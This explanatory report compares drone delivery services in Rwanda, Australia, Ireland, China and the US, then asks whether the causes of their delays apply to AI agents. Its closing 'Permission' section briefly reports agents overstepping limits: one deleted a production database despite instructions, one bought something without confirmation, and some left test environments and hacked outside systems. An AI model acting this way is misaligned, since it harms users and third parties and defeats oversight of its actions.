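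Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes how an order works. The national blood bank sends stock to Zipline's base two or three times a week. A hospital orders by call or text, and staff at the base pack the blood and launch the drone in under ten minutes. The drone drops the package by parachute at an agreed spot and flies home. The whole delivery takes 15 minutes to an hour.

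Gavi's *Rwanda launches world's first national drone delivery service powered by Zipline* (2016) said the new service would make up to 150 flights a day to 21 facilities. Zipline made far fewer, with just over 10,000 flights by January 2019, or about 12 a day, according to Fortune. The service was therefore routine well before it reached a large scale. By the time of a later national agreement, Zipline supplied 75% of the blood used outside the capital, Kigali, and served more than 400 hospitals and clinics, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Zipline, Government of Rwanda Announce Partnership to Serve Entire Country*.

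### What the drones changed

In the main evaluation, published in The Lancet Global Health in 2022, researchers from the University of British Columbia and Rwanda studied 20 health facilities between 2015 and 2019. UBC News' *Drones get blood to patients faster—and reduce waste* (2022) calls it one of the first studies of drone delivery to measure outcomes rather than feasibility.

The researchers used Zipline's records of 12,733 blood orders from March 2017 to December 2019, 43% of them emergencies, to estimate how much time the drones saved. An order took 49.6 minutes on average, including packing. This was 79 minutes faster than the regional blood centre's estimate of the driving time and 98 minutes faster than Google Maps' estimate. The saving ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the distance and the state of the road.

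The road times in this comparison are estimates, not measurements, so they are much less reliable than the drone times. The two estimates differ by 19 minutes, and neither necessarily allows for a flooded road or a hospital whose only vehicle is out. The true saving could be more or less than 79 minutes.

To estimate the effect on waste, the researchers used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. After the drones arrived, about seven fewer units of blood expired each month (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.8), a fall of 67% after a year, which implies that the facilities would otherwise have lost 10 or 11 units a month. Waste fell because a hospital that can get blood within the hour doesn't need to keep as much in its fridge. But the method has no comparison group, so if Rwanda also improved its stock management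 in those years, some of the fall could be due to that instead.

The evaluation did not measure whether patients did better or whether the service was worth its cost. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, makes the general point that faster delivery matters only if it changes how soon patients get treatment, what hospitals have in stock or how quickly test results come back.

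*Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a later study by Jeon, Lucarelli, Mazarati and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. Because Zipline reached hospitals at different times, the study could compare the change at hospitals that had just gained drone delivery with the change over the same months at hospitals still without it. This removes any improvement that all hospitals shared. Deaths in hospital from bleeding after childbirth fell by 51%, and deaths among trauma patients by 30%. Hospitals wasted 40% less blood, a smaller fall than in the Lancet study, but the two studies used different methods.

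The health gains were concentrated in hospitals near a drone base, which also gave more transfusions. This is probably because a patient who is bleeding heavily can wait 15 minutes for plasma but not an hour. A one-hour flight to a distant hospital could therefore be too slow, even if it replaced a three-hour drive.

A 2026 review, *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, describes the 51% figure as awaiting independent confirmation because it had appeared only outside peer-reviewed journals. A peer-reviewed journal has since published the study, but one co-author works for Rwanda's health ministry, and the evidence would be stronger if a second team repeated the analysis. Neither study shows whether drones are the cheapest way to get these results.

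### An easier job than a back garden

Zipline's task in Rwanda was technically much simpler than Amazon's in an American suburb. Zipline delivered to 21 known places, each with staff expecting the package and room for a parachute to land. It could check every drop zone and route before the first flight. The drone didn't have to recognise a dog or a swimming pool. It also didn't have to hover, so it avoided the difficult change between hovering and winged flight that brought down an Amazon drone in 2021. By contrast, Wing's Melbourne service offered delivery to more than 250,000 people from one shopping centre when it opened (Wing, 2024).

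Zipline also needed far fewer bases. In its first two years its drones flew about 30 miles per trip, so the average delivery went roughly 15 miles, twice as far as Amazon's MK30 can reach. Two bases served 29 hospitals by June 2020. Few private aircraft fly low over Rwanda, so a mid-air collision is less likely there than over Dallas.

Rwanda, however, has about 500 people per square kilometre, half the density of the illustrative suburb used earlier to calculate the risk to people on the ground. With the other inputs unchanged, a drone there would have to crash less than once in 5,000 hours to keep deaths below one in 10 million hours. Zipline's first 300,000 miles took about 5,000 hours at its cruising speed. Even with no crashes, those hours would only show a crash rate below one in 1,700 hours. So Rwanda accepted the service before its flight record alone could have shown that it met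 such a limit.

It was reasonable for Rwanda to accept uncertainty about the drone flights, since they carried blood to people who might die without it. A regulator has much less reason to accept the same uncertainty for deliveries of takeaway coffee.

Low volume was also affordable because each parcel was valuable. In the illustrative cost model, a site's fixed costs are $1,550 a day, or about $130 per delivery at 12 deliveries a day. Wages are much lower in Rwanda, so Zipline's real cost was probably well below that. A health ministry might pay even $130 for a delivery of emergency plasma, but no café could pay that much per delivery.

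Rwanda's later expansion suggests that timing depended on the type of delivery as well as the regulator. The latest expansion Zipline has announced there includes a third long-range base and the country's first urban delivery network. Rwanda's government was as willing as any to let Zipline fly, yet the urban network came years after the rural one. Funding may explain some of the delay, since the US government is backing the expansion, but Zipline also had no aircraft suited to small urban drop points until it unveiled the P2 in 2023.

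### Wing leaves Australia

Wing had a public service in Australia from April 2019 and a cooperative regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority. It also needed a noise approval from Australia's Department of Infrastructure. Two drone delivery companies had this approval by January 2024, according to the department's *FOI 25-034*.

In 2022 Wing made more than 1,000 deliveries on some days in Logan, a city near Brisbane that it called the drone delivery capital of the world. A year later its Australian manager put the figure for the whole country at around 1,000 a day. Even that rate can't have lasted, because it would have produced nearly 1.1 million deliveries in Australia alone from 2022 to 2024. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) put the company's total for all countries and all years at just over 800,000, and a month later *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery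 service* (sUAS News, 2026) put it at well over one million.

Australia loosened its limit for the Melbourne launch in 2024, letting each Wing pilot oversee up to 50 drones, more than three times as many as before. Raju lists the American limit for Wing's paid deliveries as 32 drones and six sites per pilot. If a pilot costs $50 an hour and each drone makes 2.5 deliveries an hour, as assumed earlier, the Australian limit saves about 23 cents a delivery compared with the American one. That is useful, but it would not keep a service going if it had too few orders.

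Wing stopped flying in Australia on 16 January 2026, when it ended its partnership there with the delivery app DoorDash. It had already left Canberra in 2023. A spokesperson told Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, that the company wanted to focus on demand in the United States. Wing therefore left a country where it had been allowed to fly for seven years to focus on one that still had no general rule for such flights.

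### Manna and the Irish councils

Manna's case is closer to a lack of permission, but the aviation regulator was not the obstacle. Manna flew under European Union aviation rules and served five places in Ireland, starting in small towns and moving to the suburbs of Dublin and Cork. On 19 June 2026 it announced that it was stopping all Irish deliveries.

In a statement published by sUAS News as *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations in Dublin and* (2026), Manna blamed the lack of a national policy, which left each launch site to the local planning system. Other reporting supports this. The Irish Times' *Manna’s Irish growth plans grounded for now by local opposition* (2026) reported a day earlier that Manna had failed to get permission for a hub in south Dublin. Corry's *Manna blames planning system setbacks* (2026) reported that councils also refused retention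 permission, which a developer in Ireland needs to keep something already built, and that residents had complained about noise and privacy.

Planning may not be the only reason for the announcement. In Blanchardstown, its most established market, Manna made almost 90,000 deliveries between February 2024 and June 2026, or about 105 a day. The illustrative cost model gives about $20 a delivery at that volume, far above Manna's $4 target. The Irish Times' *Drone delivery company Manna racks up losses of €50m* (2026) appeared three days before the announcement. A company with losses that large has to choose where to spend its money, and a policy gap is an easier reason to give the public than weak demand. Still, Manna could hardly have increased its volume without more hubs, and councils were refusing them.

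Manna calls its decision to stop deliveries in Ireland a pause. Its founder, Bobby Healy, wrote "We will be back" on the day of the announcement, according to *Drone delivery firm Manna to cease deliveries in Ireland* (Walsh, 2026). The company is keeping its engineering work in Ireland and investing its delivery money in the United States, Britain and other markets.

### Meituan's lockers

Meituan began work on drones in 2017 and made its first delivery to real customers in Shenzhen in early 2021, according to Yicai Global's *Meituan Launches Its Second Drone Delivery Network in China*. It made the task easier by choosing where the parcels land. Its urban drones often fly a set route to a machine that stores the parcel in a locker, and the customer walks over to collect it. Meituan can also land drones on simple pads or lower parcels on a line, according to IT之家's *美团无人机低空物流配送服务累计完成订单超100万单*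 (2026).

Fixed pick-up points suit a city where few people have gardens. They also suit parks, where couriers on the ground have trouble finding customers, according to 凤凰网's *英媒赞叹中国无人机送货* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. They are less convenient than delivery to the door.

Meituan had made more than 450,000 deliveries on 53 routes by the end of 2024, according to TechNode (2025). *Meituan secures first nationwide low-altitude logistics operating license* (Cheng, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company received China's first nationwide certificate for low-altitude logistics from the Civil Aviation Administration of China. Meituan's total deliveries reached 740,000 by the end of 2025 and more than a million by the end of June 2026, an average of about 800 a day in 2025 and 1,400 a day in the first half of 2026.

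Meituan had 65 routes by May 2026, so 800 deliveries a day averages about 12 per route, though its busiest site now handles more than 400 a day. These figures come from remarks by Mao Yinian, who runs the drone business, repeated in *外卖员将迎来失业潮？* (2026) on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网. Mao said that flying at night and in the rain had raised orders, that one person could now watch 50 drones when it once took two people to watch one, and that the business was not yet profitable.

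According to *Meituan's Drone Delivery Infrastructure Goes Into Commercial Service* (Lu, 2026), Meituan first described its network as past the testing stage in May 2026. That was nine years after the project began and more than a year after the national certificate.

### Was the FAA the difference?

The table sets the four foreign services beside Amazon's in the United States.

| Service | Need | Airspace | Regulator | Type of drop | Payer |
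|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline, Rwanda | Blood where roads are poor | Few low-flying aircraft | National authority, under a government that wanted the service | Parachute, at a hospital | Government, with donor money |
| Wing, Australia | Coffee, meals and groceries | Suburbs | Civil Aviation Safety Authority, plus a noise approval | On a line, to a garden | Households and shops |
| Manna, Ireland | Takeaways and groceries | Suburbs | Irish Aviation Authority under EU rules, plus councils for sites | To a garden, from 14 metres | Households and shops |
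| Meituan, Shenzhen | Food in parks, campuses and offices | Set routes over a dense city | Civil Aviation Administration of China | Often into a locker | Customers, at about the price of ground delivery |
| Amazon, United States | Fast shopping | Suburbs, with some aircraft that don't broadcast their position | FAA, plus cities for sites | Dropped from 13 feet, to a yard | Customers, with a subsidy from Amazon |

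Zipline's record is the best evidence that American regulation caused much of the delay. The company flew routinely in Rwanda about seven years before the FAA let it fly without observers. Wing's history is also evidence, since it probably flew without observers in Australia more than four years before it could do so in the United States.

Some of the delay in the United States was technical, though, because Zipline needed its microphones to detect light aircraft that don't broadcast their position. A slower regulator and a harder technical problem would each cause a delay, and comparing the United States with Rwanda can't fully separate the two because both the regulators and the airspace differ.

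Regulation explains Amazon's delay less well. If the FAA had been the main obstacle, Amazon could have opened in a country with an easier regulator, as Wing did. Amazon ran a trial in England, but it never became a public service. In October 2026, seven years after Wing opened in Canberra, Information Age's *Amazon’s delivery drones heading Down Under* (2026) reported that Amazon was only evaluating Australia and advertising for someone to handle the approvals. Amazon also didn't settle the drone's basic design until 2019, and no regulator could have approved it before then.

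Growth after the first customer was also slow outside the United States. Wing took about three years to reach 1,000 deliveries a day in Australia, and Meituan took about five in China. Amazon made its first American customer delivery in December 2022 and was making thousands a day by August 2026, less than four years later. Most of Amazon's extra delay therefore came before it had any American customers.

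## How fast did drone delivery grow from 2023 to 2026?

Walmart's drone partners delivered about 15 orders a day between 2021 and the autumn of 2023, and roughly 10,000 a day in the summer of 2026. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the whole industry. Wing, Zipline and Amazon announce totals when they reach a milestone, and they often change what they count.

| Year | Wing | Zipline | Amazon |
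|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No total; about 1,000 a day in Australia | 750,000 in total by September | 100 in total by May, from two US sites |
| 2024 | No total | 1 million in total by about February | No total; MK30 service from two sites in November |
| 2025 | No total; 18 Walmart stores around Dallas in June | About 1.5 million in total by July | No total; no flights for much of January to April |
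| 2026 | Just over 800,000 in total by spring, well over 1 million by June | 2 million in total by January, over 2.5 million by July | "Hundreds of thousands" from January to August; nine US sites in May, 11 in August |

*Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026) reports more than 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, a million of them in the previous year, which implies a total of about 1.5 million in July 2025. Zipline took about 17 months to get there from one million, at roughly 1,000 deliveries a day. It then added half a million about every six months, or about 2,700 a day. The earlier rate is oddly low, because Zipline seemed to be making 1,500 deliveries a day in the winter before those 17 months. Either its deliveries fell in 2024 or one of the rounded totals was out of date.

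These totals cover four continents and include blood for hospitals as well as meals for households. The best figure for deliveries to American homes covers only the area around Dallas and Fort Worth. According to Dina, Zipline made more than a million deliveries there between January and 5 November 2026, or about 3,200 a day.

Wing's delivery figures have the largest gaps. In January 2026 it announced no total, only that its deliveries around Dallas and Atlanta had tripled in six months (Retail TouchPoints, *Walmart to Expand Drone Delivery to 150 More Stores in 2026*, 2026). Its two totals for 2026 are about a month apart and differ by roughly 200,000 deliveries or more. Either Wing was making nearly 7,000 deliveries a day that spring or the lower total was already out of date.

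PPC Land points out that "hundreds of thousands" of drone deliveries is the only cumulative number in Amazon's August statement. Spread over 1 January to 19 August, that is between about 900 and 3,900 a day. If Amazon was making 3,000 a day, drones carried about one in 6,700 of the nearly 20 million parcels it delivers daily in the United States. Even 20,000 drone deliveries a day, probably more than all American operators made together that summer, would equal only 0.1% of Amazon's US parcels.

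### Walmart's count

Walmart has published a running total of drone deliveries more often than any of the drone companies. Its total includes deliveries by both Wing and Zipline, so adding it to theirs would count many deliveries twice. The total had passed 300,000 by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the total reached a million in May 2026 and was close to two million by late August. Dividing the increase from one total to the next by the number of days between them gives an average daily rate.

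| Period | Walmart drone deliveries | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to autumn 2023 | 10,000 | about 15 |
| Autumn 2023 to June 2025 | 140,000 | about 230 |
| June to October 2025 | 150,000 | about 1,300 |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 700,000 | about 3,100 |
| May to August 2026 | nearly 1 million | 8,000 to 12,000 |

Measured between the midpoints of these periods, the number of deliveries per day doubled about every five months until late 2025, and somewhat faster after that. On a chart with a linear scale, this fairly steady proportional growth looks like a long flat period followed by a sudden take-off. At 15 deliveries a day, the rate could double several times without most people noticing.

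Amazon's growth fits the flat-then-fast description better. The company made 100 deliveries in its first five months and was making thousands a day about 16 months after its early 2025 pause ended. Zipline's worldwide total fits it worst, because the company already had a large hospital business before its American service grew.

Walmart's total also helps fill the gap in Wing's record. In August, Zipline said it made a delivery every 20 seconds worldwide, or 4,320 a day. Even if all of those were for Walmart, the retailer's other partners must have made about 4,000 to 8,000 a day. Wing is by far the largest of them, so by then it was very probably making thousands of deliveries a day.

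### What changed before the growth

Walmart's growth came mainly from making more deliveries per site. In May 2022, Walmart (2022) promised 34 sites run by DroneUp by the end of that year, within reach of four million households. It had 36 by 2023, run by DroneUp and two other companies, according to GlobeSt (2026), but each averaged less than one delivery a day. 8th & Walton's *Walmart Expands Drone Delivery Network*, a summary of a trade report, counted 66 locations shortly after total deliveries passed a million. If Walmart still had about that many in August, each was making around 150 deliveries a day, more than a hundred times the 2023 rate.

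Amazon claims that its sites have the highest average volumes in the country, which is plausible given the earlier estimate of about 270 deliveries a day per site.

Several events could explain why each site became so much busier:

- August 2023: Wing began working with Walmart.
- Late 2023: the FAA let Wing and Zipline fly without visual observers.
- January 2024: Walmart (2024) announced a larger service with both companies, with delivery up to 10 miles from a store.
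- November 2024: Amazon put the MK30 into service.
- Early 2025: Zipline opened its first site for the P2, according to Walmart (2025).
- 2025: Walmart ended its partnership with DroneUp, and the FAA cleared up to 75 sites each for Wing and Zipline in the Dallas area.

Ending the use of observers was necessary, but it happened about 18 months before the steepest growth. Zipline's P2 arrived closer to that growth. Zipline (2026) says its US deliveries grew about 15% a week for seven months, which implies a start in June 2025, a few months after the P2 site opened. But Wing's deliveries tripled over nearly the same months with a different aircraft, so the P2 can't be the whole explanation. Both companies operated in the Dallas area, had Walmart as a host, and had permission to open many sites close together.

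Opening sites close together may matter a great deal. Zipline's first site in Dallas took ten weeks to reach 100 deliveries a day, while its newer sites took two days. The drone was the same, but by then people in the area had heard of the service, and the company had learned how to open a site. The busiest quarter of Wing's customers ordered three times a week, which suggests that some people order for reasons other than curiosity, but this figure leaves out the other three quarters.

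Amazon explains its growth similarly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that Prime Air "now has a design that'll scale", according to Fortune (2026). FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* (2026) attributes the expansion to the company's more than 85 same-day warehouses, which stock its 90,000 most popular products and can also serve as launch sites.

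Most of the new investment came after the growth had started. Zipline raised more than $600 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $7.6 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Delivery Startup Zipline Hits $7.6 Billion Valuation* (2026). In November it raised another $1.5 billion at a valuation of $21.5 billion, to expand its American factory and hire staff. The two rounds total about as much as Amazon had spent on its whole drone programme by April 2022.

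### Amazon's 500 cities and towns

In August 2026 Amazon said it would serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served then. That means it was serving about 80 from 11 sites, or seven or eight per site. If new sites each covered as many, Amazon would need about 66 sites in total.

Jassy told shareholders that the service would reach communities with 30 million customers by the end of 2026. At the earlier estimate of about 450,000 people around each site, that would also take about 66 sites.

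Amazon was still far from that in late November. It began service around Nashville on 23 November, its second Tennessee market after Memphis. The Nashville Focal's *Amazon Drone Delivery Takes Flight in Metro Nashville* (2026) lists 14 other areas, including Chicago, Cleveland, Atlanta, Boise and Columbus, all added since August. That makes 16 metropolitan areas, up from ten in August, or 17 if San Antonio, which was on Amazon's August list, is still open.

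Amazon has not published a new count of towns, and it may have several sites in some areas. A site near Chicago or Cleveland, where suburbs are small and numerous, could also cover many more towns than a site in Texas. But even if each of the seven new areas added 25 towns, the total would be about 255, roughly half the target. Amazon will probably miss the target unless it has opened many sites that the list doesn't show or opens dozens in December.

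A town can also count as served even if many of its residents can't order. Greenawalt notes that not every address in a listed ZIP code is eligible. Walmart's experience with its 36 early stores is a reason to watch the number of deliveries more closely than the number of places served.

### The targets still open

| Who | Target | Deadline | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nearly 500 US cities and towns | End of 2026 | About 80 in August; 16 or 17 metropolitan areas in late November |
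| Wing and Walmart | More than 270 stores, reaching 40 million people | 2027 | 66 Walmart locations with all partners in mid-2026; more than 3 million customers in October |
| Walmart and Zipline | 300 more sites | No firm date | 21 sites in November |
| Uber and Zipline | 1 million deliveries a day | End of 2029 | About 3,200 a day around Dallas, averaged over 2026 |
| Amazon | 500 million packages a year | End of the decade | Thousands a day in August |

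Wing and Walmart have used both "by 2027" and "in 2027" in their statements, which could differ by a year. In June 2025 the two companies served 18 stores around Dallas and planned 100 more, according to Retail Insight Network. A year later Walmart had 66 drone locations across all its partners, so the store count was behind the announcements.

*Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that more than three million customers had access in October 2026, or about 45,000 for each of the 66 locations. Reaching 40 million people from 270 stores would mean about 148,000 per store. Either the new stores would need to have far more people around them, or the companies are counting customers in one figure and all residents in the other.

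Silberstein (2026), in *Walmart more than doubles planned drone delivery sites*, reports that Walmart plans to add 300 Zipline sites over "the next several years". The plan has no completion date, so it would be hard to say whether Walmart was behind schedule.

The Uber target is specific enough for some arithmetic. Going from 3,200 deliveries a day to a million is an increase of about 312 times, or 8.3 doublings:

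log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 3,200) ≈ 8.3

Zipline would have to double its volume about every four and a half months over the 38 months from early November 2026 to the end of 2029.

The starting figure is rough because it leaves out Zipline's customers in Arkansas, Houston, Cleveland and abroad, and averages over a year in which volume was rising. Zipline's totals give a sense of how far off it could be. The company made about 550,000 deliveries worldwide from January to mid-July, so at least 450,000 of the million around Dallas came in the following 16 weeks. That is about 4,000 a day, or more if hospitals abroad account for much of the earlier total. If the starting rate was 4,000 a day in September, deliveries would need to double about every five months, which is only slightly easier.

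Walmart's deliveries have grown at about that pace for several years, so it isn't impossible. Zipline's worldwide growth has been slower. It made a delivery every 30 seconds in January and one every 20 seconds in August, a 50% increase in seven months. If that growth continued, it would be making about 45,000 deliveries a day at the end of 2029. Its early growth of 15% a week in the United States could not have lasted, since seven months at that rate multiplies volume by 66.

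It is also unclear whether the million includes only orders placed through Uber. Chen (2026), in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*, reported in August that the first drone deliveries for Uber Eats would start later in the year, so if only Uber orders count, the starting figure is close to zero. Uber is also an investor in Zipline, so its target isn't an independent estimate.

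Finding launch sites for a million deliveries a day looks harder than building the drones. A drone that makes 2.5 deliveries an hour for 15 hours a day makes about 37, so a million a day would take roughly 27,000 drones. Zipline's factory can build up to 20,000 a year. The FAA's national environmental review allows an average of 1,150 deliveries a day per site, so a million would take about 870 sites. Walmart's existing and promised Zipline sites total 321.

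Zipline estimates that Americans already order 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, and told Sataua that demand could reach 55 billion if the whole country ordered like the Dallas area. That would be about 150 million a day, or nearly one every two days for each American. Wing's Australian customers, who lived near the shops and were used to the service, ordered 30 to 45 times less than that per resident, so Zipline is probably extrapolating from its keenest customers.

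Amazon's target of 500 million drone deliveries a year is about 1.4 million a day, or around 7% of its present parcel volume. Its drone deliveries would have to double about every five months to grow from 3,000 a day in August 2026 to that rate by the middle of 2030. Each of its two planned sites near Chicago was to have 12 to 20 drones, enough for about 450 to 750 deliveries a day if every drone stayed busy for 15 hours. Amazon would need 1,800 to 3,000 sites of that size, or fewer, much larger ones.

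Demand could also fall short of the target. Satish Jindel, whose firm ShipMatrix produced the estimate of nearly 20 million parcels a day, told FreightWaves that more than 90% of customers don't need a package on the day it is due to arrive. If the same share applies to parcels, fewer than two million of Amazon's a day are urgent, and drones would have to carry about 70% of them to reach the target. Some of those are too heavy for drones, and others go to apartments. Amazon would therefore need many new orders, such as for the forgotten ingredient or cold medicine that people now drive to a shop to buy.

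## Do the causes of delay in drone delivery apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as repairing a program, settling a customer's complaint or booking a flight. As with drones, a convincing demonstration can come long before people can rely on the service. But an agent has no airframe, and its maker can copy it at almost no cost, so some causes of the drones' delay may hardly affect agents.

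### Slow adoption or fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

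Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also say self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of testing. The FAA's "crawl-walk-run" policy for drones works in much the same way.

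In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. In one study they cite, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding to adopt it. In another, use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They call AI "near-trivial to integrate" because people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

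They also reject the lesson from self-driving cars. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, they think self-driving cars were slow to develop because the machines learned inefficiently, which better AI could fix. That argument is about how fast a machine can learn, not how much evidence other people need before they trust it. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because everyone knows roughly how human drivers go wrong, and one teenager's bad habits affect one car. A software fault affects every machine running the same version, as Amazon found when two MK30s crashed four minutes apart.

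Others expect AI agents to be deployed quickly because they can be copied. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel calls the supposed lag in adoption "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that firms would hire AI quickly if it could do the work, and that once it can, billions of copies on a server could pool what each has learned. He expects this to happen in the next decade or two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the hardware used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it. He allows that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit them.

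This dispute is partly about measurement. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A majority of American doctors use AI, but that figure includes the use of software that transcribes their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users is a bit like counting the towns a drone company serves instead of its deliveries.

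They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made the software choose the model automatically. People had been slow to adopt the new models, but the remedy was a change to the product, which took far less time than rebuilding a factory.

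None of these figures measures agents separately. The clearest sign of wide use is in programming. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of developers already used AI, but that figure also includes developers who use tools that only suggest code.

The deepest disagreement is about whether AI will soon begin to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the slow-adoption framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as this. In a 2025 article, the AI Futures Project said it expected rapid self-improvement within two to ten years. If it is right, the drone record is of little use for predicting what follows, because drones did not help to design their successors.

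### Untested conditions

Some of the MK30's faults, such as the interference from desert dust near Phoenix, appeared only in service. AI products also have faults that appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which "went off the rails" in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns.

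In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, for this kind of weakness. They used 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail at random about a fifth of the time.

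Most models performed well with the broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request. A company could therefore test an agent thoroughly with its own wording and still see it fail when customers phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their changes cover only some of the conditions an agent would meet in use.

This cause applies to agents too, but it should delay them less. Amazon's fix for the dust problem took more than two months and needed the FAA's approval. A software company can usually correct a fault for every customer within days, without anyone's permission. It can also spread a fault just as fast. The AI Futures Project describes how the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok in 2025. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and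 millions of people kept using it afterwards.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

0.99ⁿ

which is 90% for 10 steps and only about 37% for 100. To finish a 100-step task nine times in ten, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

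Real agents do better than this because they can notice an error and try again. The table shows how much that helps over 100 steps if the agent checks each step, gets one retry when the check finds an error, and never rejects a correct step. Except in the last row, the retry has the usual 99% chance of success.

| Checking at each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Finds half of the errors | 60% |
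| Finds 90% of the errors | 90% |
| Finds every error | 99% |
| Finds every error, but half of the retries repeat it | 61% |

The last row matters because one model often does both the work and the checking. If it misread the instructions the first time, it may well misread them again. An outside check, such as a test that runs the finished program, is much more useful than having the same model check its own work.

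Some of an AI agent's actions can't be undone and retried. An agent can rewrite a paragraph repeatedly, but it can't take back a payment that has cleared or restore a deleted database that has no backup. Drones face a similar risk on every flight, since they can cancel a delivery but can't undo a crash.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, skilled people first do each task, and the time they take is its length. The model then attempts each task around eight times, and a curve fitted to the results gives the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours.

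A 50% success rate is poor for anything that matters. In METR's 2025 measurements, the horizon at 80% success was about five times shorter than at 50%. If the fitted curve keeps its shape, the horizon at 99% is about 200 times shorter than at 50% (5 raised to the power ln 99 ÷ ln 4, or about 207). A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of about an hour and a half at 80% and about two minutes at 99%.

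That last figure is an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, just showing that a pass rate is above 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. If so, and if horizons double every six months (an illustrative rate), the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% level after about 14 months, and the 99% horizon after almost four years. Even the longer delay is much shorter than Amazon's.

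The true lag may be longer than calculated, because METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also says that the strongest models had nearly saturated even its enlarged set of tasks, so the tests can no longer measure the best agents well.

Rabanser and colleagues found a less hopeful trend when they scored reliability separately from accuracy. They scored an agent's consistency over five runs as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least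 as consistent as larger ones.

This is good evidence that models don't automatically become dependable as they improve, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agent on each. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness scores, so the average had little room to rise. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and at least OpenAI has released stronger ones since.

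### Permission

American drone companies had to persuade the FAA that a flight was safe before they could offer it to customers. Most AI agents have had no equivalent step. Companies released them and found some of the problems in use. Rabanser and colleagues list several early cases. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, Reuters reported that December.

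AI developers do hold models back themselves. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's customers had only a short wait, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to *AI #195* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. By contrast, when the FAA refused to relax its limits on the MK27-2 in 2022, Amazon's next model was two years from service.

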